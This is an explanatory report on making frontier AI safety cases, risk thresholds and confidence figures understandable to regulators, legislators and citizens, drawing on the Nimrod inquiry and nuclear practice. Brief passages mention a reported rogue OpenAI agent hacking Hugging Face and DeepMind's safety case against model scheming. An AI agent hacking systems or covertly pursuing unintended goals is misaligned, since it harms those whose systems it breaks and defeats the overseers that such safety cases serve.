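# Making AI safety cases and risk metrics understandable to legislators, regulators and citizens

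## What are safety cases and risk metrics, and who has to act on them?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and oil installations write safety cases to get a regulator's permission to operate. Since about 2024, AI developers and government institutes have been adapting the method to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). A risk metric is any number, level or label that expresses how dangerous an AI system is, such as a score on a hacking test or a yearly probability of mass deaths.

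Specialists produce safety cases and risk metrics, but most of the people who act on them, such as board members, regulators, legislators and judges, have other training. An *overseer* is anyone who has authority over an AI developer's decisions without being a specialist in the evidence. Citizens rarely have this authority, but the decisions affect them and they elect some of the overseers.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Before then, safety in such industries usually meant following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that rule-following gave companies little reason to examine their systems as a whole, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). With a safety case, reviewers presume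 the system unsafe until the company convinces them otherwise. It is hard to establish whether this prevents accidents, and Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence either way. Most practitioners think the method works, but some critics think it creates false assurance.

Feakins and colleagues quote a definition from the older industries that requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The definition does not specify who must be able to understand the case.

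### The four parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and they sketch each part for an imaginary AI model.

- **Scope** fixes the conditions under which the case holds. In the sketch, the model has a trillion parameters, and anyone with a free account can use it online while a second AI system flags suspected misuse to staff. The developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and added tools. Once the model outgrows that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.
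- **The objective** states what "safe enough" means. The sketch puts the limit at a chance of one in ten million per year that the model causes an event killing 1,000 people or more.
- **The argument** connects the evidence to the objective. Here the developer argues that the model lacks every dangerous ability on a list, and so could not cause serious harm even if it tried.
- **The evidence** includes test results, a report from outside attackers whom the developer hired to probe the model, and a record of how experts drew up the list of dangerous abilities.

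The argument sets a safety case apart from other safety paperwork. A developer may run every recommended test and publish all the scores without explaining why those scores mean the model is safe to release. Buhl and colleagues think such an argument is arguably already implicit in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. If the developer writes the argument out, readers can see it and dispute it.

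### A worked example: the cyber-misuse template

The best-developed public example of an AI safety case concerns hacking. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to give attackers meaningful help. The paper came from researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the wording of the top-level claim, the single statement that the whole case is meant to establish: "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk".

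Nobody can test that sentence directly, so the template splits it into two sub-claims. The first is that, even with its safeguards removed, the model would not make attackers who use known methods more capable in any realistic setting. The second is "The AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". They are separate because analysts can list the known kinds of attack and test a model on them, but cannot write a test for a kind of attack that does not exist yet.

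Below the conventional-attack claim, the argument descends in steps.

1. The developer picks *risk models*, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's example, a person with technical skills but no security training looks for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure and exploits them. The developer starts with the easiest scenarios, on the reasoning that a model which cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
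2. For each risk model, the developer chooses *proxy tasks* to stand in for the real crime. These are mostly "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters.
3. The developer sets a pass mark by estimating how well people at different skill levels do on the same tasks without help from the model.
4. Testers run the model and report, for instance, that it did not score above the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", one rung up from the untrained attacker.

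This chain relies on two kinds of reasoning. In *decomposition*, the developer breaks a broad claim into parts, and a sceptical reader should ask whether the list of parts is complete. In *substitution*, the developer replaces a claim about the world with a claim about a test, and the reader should ask whether the test resembles real-world conditions. A *defeater* is a specific doubt that would undermine a claim if it proved correct, and Goemans and colleagues include several in the template. For example, commercial pressure might lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly. Governments may be keeping some methods of attack secret, which would leave gaps in the list of risk models. A hostile state may have better training data than the testers, and could get better performance from the model than they did.

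The novel-attack claim rests on three pieces of evidence: the developer monitors for new kinds of attack, has a procedure for revising the safety case if one appears, and has an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues again note defeaters. Harm could spread faster than anyone responds, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to shut down its own product. Feakins and colleagues make a more basic objection, that no argument connects the evidence to the claim. The objection is a good one, because showing that a developer would probably notice a novel attack through monitoring does not show that the model poses no risk of one. A reader can see this gap without knowing about hacking if somebody has laid the claim and its evidence side by side.

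The template dates from November 2024, and the argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous stops working as models become more capable. Buhl and colleagues expected models to pass the thresholds for dangerous capabilities eventually, after which developers would have to argue that safeguards work or that the model can be trusted. In July 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that a rogue OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A developer could hardly make the template's conventional-attack claim, as worded, about such a system. The top-level claim could stay the same, but the developer would need a different argument to support it.

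### Where risk metrics come in

AI policy often uses two kinds of limit. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards, while a risk threshold is a level of likely harm above which a risk is judged unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a template for a cyber risk threshold, in which the likelihood that criminals use the system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Older industries set such numbers long ago. American aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 for each plant, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

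A safety case can use a metric as evidence or as part of its objective. The apprentice-level score in the cyber template is evidence, so testers can settle a dispute over it by running the test again. The one-in-ten-million limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is part of the objective, because it defines the word "unacceptable". No experiment will show whether that limit is right, since the answer depends on how much risk people will accept and what they get in return.

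Goemans and colleagues chose not to put a number on "unacceptable". They reasoned that nobody could yet estimate AI risk reliably enough to check a numerical limit, and that tying test scores to one would suggest a rigour that did not exist. They also left others to decide how much risk is acceptable once the benefits of AI are counted. This was honest, but it means someone else must define the most important word in the top-level claim. As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions, because capabilities are easier to measure than risks. They regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set the risk thresholds.

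The compromise can mislead lay readers. "The model is below the capability threshold" describes what the model can do, though it sounds like a statement about safety. It becomes one only if the developer also explains why models below the threshold are safe enough, which Buhl and colleagues say any proper safety case must do. Confidence is how strongly the argument and evidence justify believing a claim, and it is separate from any probability stated within the claim.

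### Who reads them, and for what decision

In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, a developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker receives the result. The reviewer is usually a specialist, but the decision-maker may well not be. Barrett and colleagues (2025) write that the executives who decide on a release "may have limited technical background". Legislators, courts and the public are further removed from the evidence and have other decisions to make.

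| Reader | Decision | What the reader has to settle about the cyber-misuse case |
|---|---|---|
| Executive or board member | Whether to release the model | Whether the remaining doubts are small enough to take responsibility for |
| Regulator | Whether to allow the release or demand changes | Whether the argument and the tests meet the legal standard |
| Legislator | What the rule says | What "unacceptable" means, and who has to prove it |
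| Judge | Whether the developer broke the rule | Whether the developer had good grounds for its claims when it released the model |
| Citizen | Whether the rule is right | Whether the permitted risk is worth bearing, and for whose benefit |

Sometimes readers cannot tell whether a safety case informed a decision. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its models were not capable of *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that their developers did not intend. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers compared the case with the company's safety policy and with the document that accompanied its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, but still could not tell whether it had informed the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was a piece of research. A legislator with less expertise and less time would not be able to tell from the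 safety case alone.

### Understanding, challenging and deciding

Legibility is how well a given reader can understand a document or figure, question it and act on it. It depends on the reader as much as on the text. For example, a chart of capture-the-flag scores is legible to a security engineer but means almost nothing to a judge.

Plain language helps people understand a safety case, but it isn't enough on its own. In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) ask for cases to be written in plain and, where possible, non-technical language, so that people outside the company can probe the argument and find its weaknesses. The top-level claim of the cyber template already meets that standard, since its most technical term is "cyber", but it doesn't specify how much risk it allows.

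A reader might achieve three things, the most modest of which is to *understand the conclusion*. A minister who has understood the cyber case can say that the developer believes its model is too weak to help an amateur attack infrastructure and promises to watch for new kinds of attack. The minister also knows that the case covers hacking but not biological weapons.

To *challenge the conclusion*, the minister has to ask further questions, such as who picked the test tasks, whether anyone outside the company repeated the tests, and how an emergency shutdown would work if people had already downloaded copies of the model. Some challenges need only common sense and a clear understanding of the argument, but others, such as whether the testers drew out the model's full ability, require an expert.

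A safety case does not contain everything a reader needs to *decide on it*. Goemans and colleagues deliberately leave the model's benefits out of their template, so a reader who understood every line would still have to judge what risk is worth taking.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what a decision-maker should be able to do with a safety case. It lists five capabilities: reasoning through why the claims follow, explaining the case in one's own words, predicting how it would change if a piece of evidence weakened, challenging it with plausible defeaters (reasons it could be wrong), and revising it. Decision-makers need these capabilities for the safety argument, the system, the decision itself and how that decision was framed. For example, a board might understand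 everything about a proposed release but never ask why it was given release as the option to consider.

Barrett and colleagues do not expect one person to follow every detail. They have the decision-maker list what he or she does not understand and ask whether the decision depends on each item. Where it does, the decision-maker may rely on someone else's understanding but must state why that trust is justified. They devised tests of this for a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, but nobody has taken them yet. They describe what adequate understanding would consist of, but not how many executives or officials have it.

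The three achievements are not successive stages. A citizen who cannot check a test score may still have a considered view on whether a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of a thousand deaths is tolerable. A security engineer may find flaws in the tests in an afternoon and have no special standing to say how much danger the public should accept.

### The shortage of technical staff in government

Governments need people who can challenge safety cases. Buhl and colleagues say a core lesson from older industries is that safety cases need a capable review body, because errors and confirmation bias can go undetected without one. The available figures suggest that such bodies are thinly staffed for AI.

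The European Union has the strongest legal powers of the jurisdictions for which figures exist. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand access to frontier models. Days earlier, Stan reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the whole office at more than 125 people in the autumn of 2025, with 35 more planned by the end of the year. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200. Recent job postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Recruits also have to be EU citizens, and hiring takes so long that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

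Britain has hired faster. In August 2025 its AI Security Institute reported about 250 staff, some 90 of them technical. Higher pay than the civil service normally allows helped it recruit, as did the freedom to hire from nearly any country for many technical roles. But the institute had no law equivalent to the EU's AI Act to enforce.

In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the US federal division that assesses new AI products as "tiny", without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. AI expertise is also limited across the wider government. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 56,000 federal job listings for technical work since 2016, of which just under 3% mentioned AI skills. The share rose to about 8% in 2024 before hiring fell, and since the start of 2025 the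 government has posted only 160 listings for full-time roles that explicitly require AI expertise. These listings cover every federal use of AI, from health care to benefits, so they indicate agencies' demand for AI specialists but do not measure how many could review a safety case.

In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, von Knebel calls the shortage a democratic problem as well as a technical one, since perhaps only people who work close to the most advanced systems can foresee new risks. Recruitment would ease the problem among reviewers, but even a fully staffed evaluation unit would hand its findings to a commissioner or minister who cannot check them. These figures also leave out the legislatures that write the rules and the courts that apply them.

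## What has gone wrong when the readers of a safety case could not follow it?

The best-documented failure of this kind happened in British military aviation. On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, refuelled in mid-air during a mission over Afghanistan. Soon afterwards the crew received a fire warning from the bomb bay. They turned for Kandahar and sent a mayday call, but they could not reach the fire, which was in a part of the lower fuselage with no automatic extinguishers. A Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode six minutes after the first warning (Haddon-Cave, 2013, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*). All 14 people on board died.

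Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, led the government's independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. In his executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, he concluded that the aircraft's safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident. He wrote that if its writers had worked with "proper skill, care and attention", they would have found the danger and the aircraft would have survived.

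### The hazard and the people who missed it

A duct carrying very hot air ran through a bay in the lower fuselage. The manufacturers had fitted it in about 1969, extended the system in about 1979, and added permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. During refuelling, fuel could overflow from a valve just ahead of the bay, run back along the outside of the aircraft and seep in. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the regulator Britain created after the inquiry, notes that the duct and the valve both worked as designed when this happened. There was at least an even chance that no part failed. Inspectors looking for broken parts would therefore have missed the danger. To find it, somebody had to work out what could happen when two working systems sat close together, and a safety case is supposed to contain such analysis.

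Three organisations shared responsibility for the safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. Its customer, a Ministry of Defence project team, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry report, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

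BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot-air duct. In the inquiry's summary, Haddon-Cave found that BAE gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not tell its customer how much it had left open. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. The team later rated H73 "tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader, Baber, said the team had graded an explosion in the bay "improbable", and that a higher grade would have warranted further action.

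The case also contained basic errors about the aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority says some of them arose because the people who flew and maintained the aircraft were not involved.

| Claim in the safety case | Actual condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | The duct was routinely in use throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
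| Insulation kept the outside of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some of it was in poor condition, and parts of the ducting had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 the operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight |

Ground crews at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, could have corrected most of these claims, but very few people there knew the safety case existed. The full version was available only from one computer terminal at a BAE site in Chadderton.

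### How much of this was a failure of legibility?

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) repeats a list of twelve faults that Haddon-Cave, the inquiry's author, had found in military safety cases generally. Many of the safety cases were far too long, sometimes because consultants wanted to justify their invoices or produce a report with a good "thud factor". The language was obscure. Writers gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, so readers could not pick out the few that mattered.

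These habits make a gap easy to hide, but they were probably not the main cause of the Nimrod failure. Clearer prose would not have helped a reviewer who never opened the reports, or a customer whose supplier was concealing unfinished work. The people involved also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork and had little reason to read it critically.

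A more legible case could still have made a difference. If the summary had shown that 40% of the hazards were still open, everyone at the handover meeting would have seen the problem and could have asked about it without any engineering knowledge. A version that ground crews could find and follow would have reached people who knew that the bay had no extinguishers. Haddon-Cave, a lawyer rather than an engineer, reconstructed the whole failure, but he had two years, a small team, and help from NASA, the US military and British safety regulators. An executive or minister deciding whether to approve a release will have much less time and help.

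### Haddon-Cave's remedies

Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", because their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. He said a risk case should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite (SHAPED). "Home-grown" meant that the armed forces or their regulator should stop handing the job to industry and write the case themselves, with a major role for front-line crews. "Document-lite" meant one concise case for each type of aircraft, backed by a single register of risks.

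The change of name reflects a point that Haddon-Cave took from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York. No system is absolutely safe, so a case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and identify where more work is needed. This helps lay readers because a board that hears "we control these risks" can ask what the risks are, who controls them and which ones remain, rather than only agree or disagree that "the system is safe".

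The government accepted almost all of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, as Haddon-Cave told an oil-industry conference in 2013. But the new name was not widely adopted, and the Military Aviation Authority still writes of "safety cases". It acknowledges in its manual that these too often just store evidence without connecting it to the overall claim. Military officials had known about the problem for years by then, so adopting good principles evidently did not solve it.

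### What the nuclear industry did with the lessons

British nuclear inspectors use the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), which reproduces the Nimrod findings and lists faults the regulator has seen itself. Technical staff write the case like a dissertation and forget the people who have to use it to run the plant. They paste so much detail into the main document that readers cannot find the important claims. Reviewers approve dozens of documents one at a time, and everyone assumes they fit together. An author may assume early on, without evidence, that two safety systems are far enough apart to survive the same fire, and later chapters then present this as fact.

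The regulator also describes a "good news culture" in which writers play down uncertainties and experts filling a gap in the evidence usually conclude that no further work is needed. Some probability calculations look impressive but rest on poor data. If the summary doesn't mention this, decision-makers who rely on it get an unbalanced view of the risk.

To deal with these faults, the Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a hierarchy of documents. The top one should make sense by itself and use language suited to a wide readership, while those below it hold the detailed analysis. Writers should state weaknesses openly, for example in the summary or main conclusions. This may be the most useful rule for an overseer, who will rarely find a technical weakness unaided but can ask about one that a specialist has disclosed. The rule depends on honest writers, and at the Nimrod handover it would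 have failed unless somebody had checked BAE's summary against its reports.

The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, tried something much shorter. Forbes's *Safety Case on a Page* describes a poster that hangs in the workplace and summarises the main dangers of one facility or process. The poster has a *bow-tie diagram* at its centre. The knot is the moment when staff lose control, such as a leak or a fire. The left side shows the events that could lead to it, each with the controls meant to prevent it. The right side shows the possible consequences, with the controls meant to limit them. A bow-tie diagram for the Nimrod would have had the fuel overflow on the left, the fire in the middle and the loss of the aircraft on the right, with the fire suppression system that the safety case described between the fire and the loss.

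Front-line workers helped choose the format and judged the bow-tie the easiest diagram to understand. The designers also drew on *Optimising hazard management by workforce engagement and supervision*, research on offshore oil and gas crews for the HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Its central idea was that workers who understand major hazards can help prepare the safety case as well as obey it.

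That happened at the weapons site, where staff made more than 100 posters and, in the process, found equipment that supported safety but was missing from the safety case. They also found emergency measures in the case that people probably would not use in the accident described. The posters encourage such discoveries because they include pictures of the main controls to help workers locate them. Trying to photograph the fire suppression system in the Nimrod's bay could have revealed that there wasn't one.

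The evidence for these benefits is staff feedback, reported by an employee of the organisation that devised the poster. Forbes gives no measurements of what workers understood before and after. The poster also leaves out most of the argument. It shows which controls exist but not the reasons to believe they work, and the weapons site does not treat it as a substitute for the full case. The poster suits a worker who needs to know which valve matters, but a board deciding whether to approve a system needs to see the reasoning.

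### Diagrams of the argument

Safety engineers commonly draw the reasoning of a safety case in one of two notations. In *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), each claim is a "goal", and arrows lead down from it to the smaller goals or evidence that support it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) gives the example of a pump that delivers insulin to patients. The top goal is "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use". Boxes at the side, called *context*, specify which pump this is, what counts as routine use, and what "adequately safe" means. Here it means that the makers have reduced every risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A *strategy* box states that the argument takes the hazards one at a time, and beneath it are separate goals for dangerously low blood sugar, dangerously high blood sugar and infection. Each branch ends in a piece of evidence, called a "solution",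 or carries a special mark if it still needs support.

*Claims-Arguments-Evidence*, or CAE, has fewer kinds of element. The Office for Nuclear Regulation defines a claim as a statement that can be shown to be true or false, such as that nuclear fuel will stay intact during normal operation and foreseeable faults. Evidence consists of the facts offered to support the claim, such as test results and calculations. The argument explains why those facts are enough to establish the claim.

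A reader can use either notation to look for gaps in a safety case. In a GSN drawing of the cyber-misuse template, the context box for "unacceptable" would be almost empty, because Goemans and colleagues left that definition to others. A legislator who might overlook the undefined word in a paragraph could notice the nearly empty box.

Engineers turned to diagrams because readers struggled to follow long documents. *Safety Case Development*, an early paper on the subject, explains that detailed analysis can obscure the main argument, and that the usual format, a single document read from start to finish, makes the argument's structure hard to show. But diagrams can be unwieldy too, and they can mislead. Haddon-Cave had seen GSN charts several yards long. Kelly, who devised the standard six-step method for building GSN arguments, warned that complicated coloured charts "dazzle" people and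 make them overconfident. For example, a chart might include the claim that the developer has acceptably dealt with all identified hazards and cite a hazard log as proof, when the log records a much messier situation.

There is little controlled evidence on whether either notation helps readers, and advocates and sceptics both argue mainly from professional experience. In *Safety Cases* (2020), Habli and others ask more broadly how, when and how far safety case methods meet the needs they are meant to serve, and which research methods could show this. It would be simple to design a useful experiment in which researchers plant a serious flaw in a safety case, give some officials the diagram and others the same argument in prose, and count how many in each group find the flaw. Until researchers run such tests with non-specialists, regulators have little basis for requiring one format over another.

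Practitioners tend to look at who prepared a case and who challenged it. A railway inspector told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that hiring consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective", because the people who ran the railway had to do the thinking themselves. Another witness complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the case was adequate. The Military Aviation Authority has its reviewers ask whether suitably qualified people supplied the evidence, how independent they were, and what the operator did about the last outside review. The Office for Nuclear Regulation usually expects several types of evidence for any important claim. An overseer can ask most of these questions without technical training, but may need an expert to judge the answers.

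### Does arguing for safety make people overlook danger?

Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. As Hawkins summarises her objection, people who set out to argue that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and tend to ignore contrary evidence, which is known as *confirmation bias*. This gets worse when engineers write the case after finishing the design, because an unwelcome finding then means an expensive change or a delay. She also objects that the work can become an exercise in producing a document.

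The Nimrod case had all of these faults. It was written decades after the aircraft was designed, it started from the belief that the aircraft was safe, and many of those involved regarded the task as box-ticking. If Leveson is right, the problem is the instruction to argue for safety, and making the safety case easier to read would only help spread a biased conclusion.

Hawkins accepts that current practice often has these faults but thinks a better process can correct them. In his method, the developer states a claim to find out whether it holds. After adding each layer of the argument, the developer must list possible challenges to it, decide how to deal with each, and do that work before starting the next layer. A team that claims to have covered every hazard in its log would first have to ask which hazards the log leaves out. Independent reviewers then examine the case, and the developer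 updates it when the system or its use changes.

He also separates the *risk argument*, about how the design controls each hazard, from the *confidence argument*, about why readers should trust the evidence. Writers usually mix the two, and the main argument gets lost among details of staff qualifications and testing procedures. If they were separate, an overseer could read the risk argument first and consult the confidence argument wherever a claim seemed doubtful.

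This is a good answer to the charge that safety cases must be one-sided, but it is less convincing about incentives. Hawkins demonstrates the method on a simplified insulin pump, with no commercial deadline and no manager hoping for a particular result. A team under pressure could fill its list of challenges with doubts that are easy to resolve. GSN builds on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who made rebuttals one of the basic parts of an argument, but the key to the notation that Hawkins prints has no symbol for them. Overseers therefore can't tell from the notation whether a team has left out the strongest doubts, and will have to ask for them.

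### Do the lessons carry over to AI?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, researchers from the York tradition, argued in 2026 that work on frontier AI safety cases borrows the form of the method without enough of its discipline. For example, they object that nothing in the cyber-misuse template connects a monitoring plan to the claim of no risk from novel attacks. Kelly found a similar fault in GSN charts that cite a hazard log as if that were sufficient evidence.

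The template does better than the Nimrod case in one respect, because Goemans and colleagues list defeaters for their own argument. But Hawkins's standard also requires a developer to resolve each defeater or change the argument. A template cannot do this for a real system, so whether it gets done will depend on the developers who fill the template in.

Some of the Nimrod lessons apply to AI with little change. Whoever signs a safety case should have read it, or should know who has, and should ask how many doubts remain open. The case should also describe the system that people will use. The Nimrod safety case described insulation and extinguishers that the aircraft lacked. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by testing one version of a model and releasing another, or by counting on a misuse filter that some customers can switch off. AI products also change much faster than aircraft,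 so a case that was accurate at release may soon be out of date.

Front-line knowledge is harder to apply to AI. A mechanic at Kinloss could look into the bay and see that it had no extinguishers, but nobody can inspect a trained model that way and list what it can do. The people who run the tests or handle reports of misuse still know things that whoever writes the safety case may not, such as whether anyone reads the alerts from the misuse filter. A one-page summary like the weapons site's could let them check the safeguards, but it would not show whether the tests had found all of the model's abilities.

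Aircraft also build up a service record. The Nimrod's leak records contradicted the one-in-a-million estimate, and anyone who compared the two would have seen the error. A new AI model has no such record when the developer writes its first safety case. The developer may be tempted to rely on the uneventful release of an earlier model. This is the same "safe anyway" assumption, with a much shorter record to support it.

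The "home-grown" principle fits AI badly. Haddon-Cave wanted the safety case to be produced by the armed forces, which operated the aircraft and bore the risk, instead of the manufacturer. A frontier AI developer is often both manufacturer and operator, so a home-grown case comes from the company that profits from the release, while much of the risk falls on outsiders. Governments have too few technical staff to write the cases instead. They can require an independent review, but the Nimrod project had an independent adviser too, so they would also have to require evidence that the reviewer had read the case and tested its claims against the system.

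## How can confidence in a safety case be put to someone who is not a specialist?

A reviewer who has read a whole safety case will seldom be certain that its top-level claim is true, but the claim is usually worded without any degree of confidence. The cyber-misuse template, for example, claims that there is no "unacceptable cyber risk". A minister who hears only that claim cannot tell whether the reviewer accepted it readily or after long hesitation. Barrett and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on confidence, tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in one part of the cyber-misuse case and proposed ways of presenting the answer to executives.

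### Confidence and the chance of harm

Suppose a developer claims that there is at most a 1% chance that criminals will use its model to cause more than $1 billion of damage. A reviewer might be 80% confident that the developer's argument establishes that 1% limit. The other 20% is the reviewer's doubt about the argument, not the chance of a billion-dollar attack. If the argument fails, the chance of an attack might be 2% or 30%, or it might still be below 1% for reasons the developer never gave.

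Barrett and colleagues use a weather forecast to explain the difference between a prediction and the confidence placed in it. A forecaster predicts that tomorrow will be sunny all day. Such predictions have been wrong one time in 20, so if that record is a fair guide, the forecaster can add, "I am 95% confident." The 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is, not tomorrow's weather.

A forecaster can compare thousands of predictions with what happened, but safety cases for frontier AI are too new to have a track record, so reviewers have to base their confidence on the argument itself. In some older industries, a company can instead show that it followed a standard that sets how much checking each level of risk requires. Aircraft software has such a standard, but Barrett and colleagues found none for frontier AI.

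A developer can also raise confidence in its safety case by making a weaker claim. Reviewers will have less confidence in a claim that its model poses no cyber risk at all than in a claim that the chance of serious harm is below some limit, which is easier to support. An overseer who compares two companies by confidence alone might therefore favour the one that made the weaker claim.

### A calculation for one branch of the cyber case

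Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and judging safety cases devised by the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby. Under this method, first set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), developers explain in ordinary language why a system has the properties they claim for it. They make the steps of the argument strictly logical where they can, search for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong), and record how they answered each one. They then list the remaining doubts and decide whether these are tolerable. They calculate a probability only after the argument has passed these checks.

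The calculation covers a small branch of the claim about novel attacks, in which the developer says it could detect a new kind of cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. That depends on three steps: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and the developer shuts the model down within one more. The total is seven days only if no time passes between the steps, so the developer also has to claim that there are no delays between them.

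Each step rests on a piece of evidence and an assumption about that evidence. For example, the evidence for the shutdown step is a successful drill, and the assumption is that the drill resembles a real emergency. With the claim about delays, this makes seven parts, and the branch holds only if all of them do. Barrett and colleagues invented a confidence value for each part to show how the method works.

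| Step | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within a day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Staff revise the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The company takes the model offline within a day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| No time passes between the steps | – | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the *product method*, the reviewer multiplies the results: 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17, or 17%.

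Assurance 2.0 also offers a more cautious calculation, the *sum of doubts*. The reviewer subtracts each of the seven values from 1 to get the doubt about that part, adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. Here the doubts add up to 1.5, which gives −0.5. A probability cannot be negative, so the reviewer records 0. This figure is a lower limit, so confidence could be anywhere between zero and certainty, whereas the other method gave 17% from the same seven judgments.

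Barrett and colleagues then worked out how certain each part must be if a decision-maker wants 95% confidence in this branch. If all seven parts are equally certain, the confidence *p* in each must satisfy *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* is about 99.3%. The sum of doubts gives almost the same answer, because 5% of doubt spread over seven parts is about 0.7% each. Few reviewers could honestly say they were 99.3% sure that a monitoring team would notice every new kind of attack within a day.

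A complete safety case has many more parts. If it had 70 and a reviewer was 99.3% sure of each, multiplying those percentages together would give only about 61%.

### Why the figure can mislead

The multiplication assumes that the parts are independent, which is unlikely. The same team and budget may support the monitoring, the revision and the shutdown, so a company that does one badly will probably do the others badly too. When failures tend to occur together, multiplying understates the chance that everything works. The calculation also ignores any slack between the steps. If staff revised the safety case in two days instead of five, the company could spend four days on the shutdown and still meet the limit.

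The method also penalises thorough developers. A developer who notices an extra assumption and writes it down has to multiply by one more number below 1, so the result falls. A rival who overlooked the assumption would get a higher figure. Bloomfield and Rushby let reviewers adjust the result to correct for this, but the size of the adjustment is a matter of opinion.

The same arithmetic would give higher confidence if a developer had two independent arguments, each sufficient by itself. If each were 80% convincing, there would be only a 4% chance that both failed, leaving 96% confidence. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether developers can build AI safety cases this way.

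The inputs are also uncertain, because most are judgments about future events. Barrett and colleagues tried to make these judgments easier to check by having language models play a panel of experts who estimate probabilities and explain their reasons. Other people can repeat this procedure more easily than they can reproduce a private opinion, but the panel could give the same wrong answer every time.

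Bloomfield and Rushby advise people to use confidence figures for comparisons and to give little weight to their absolute size. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which they co-wrote, restates their view that no single measurement can capture confidence. In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, researchers interviewed 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had negative views of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

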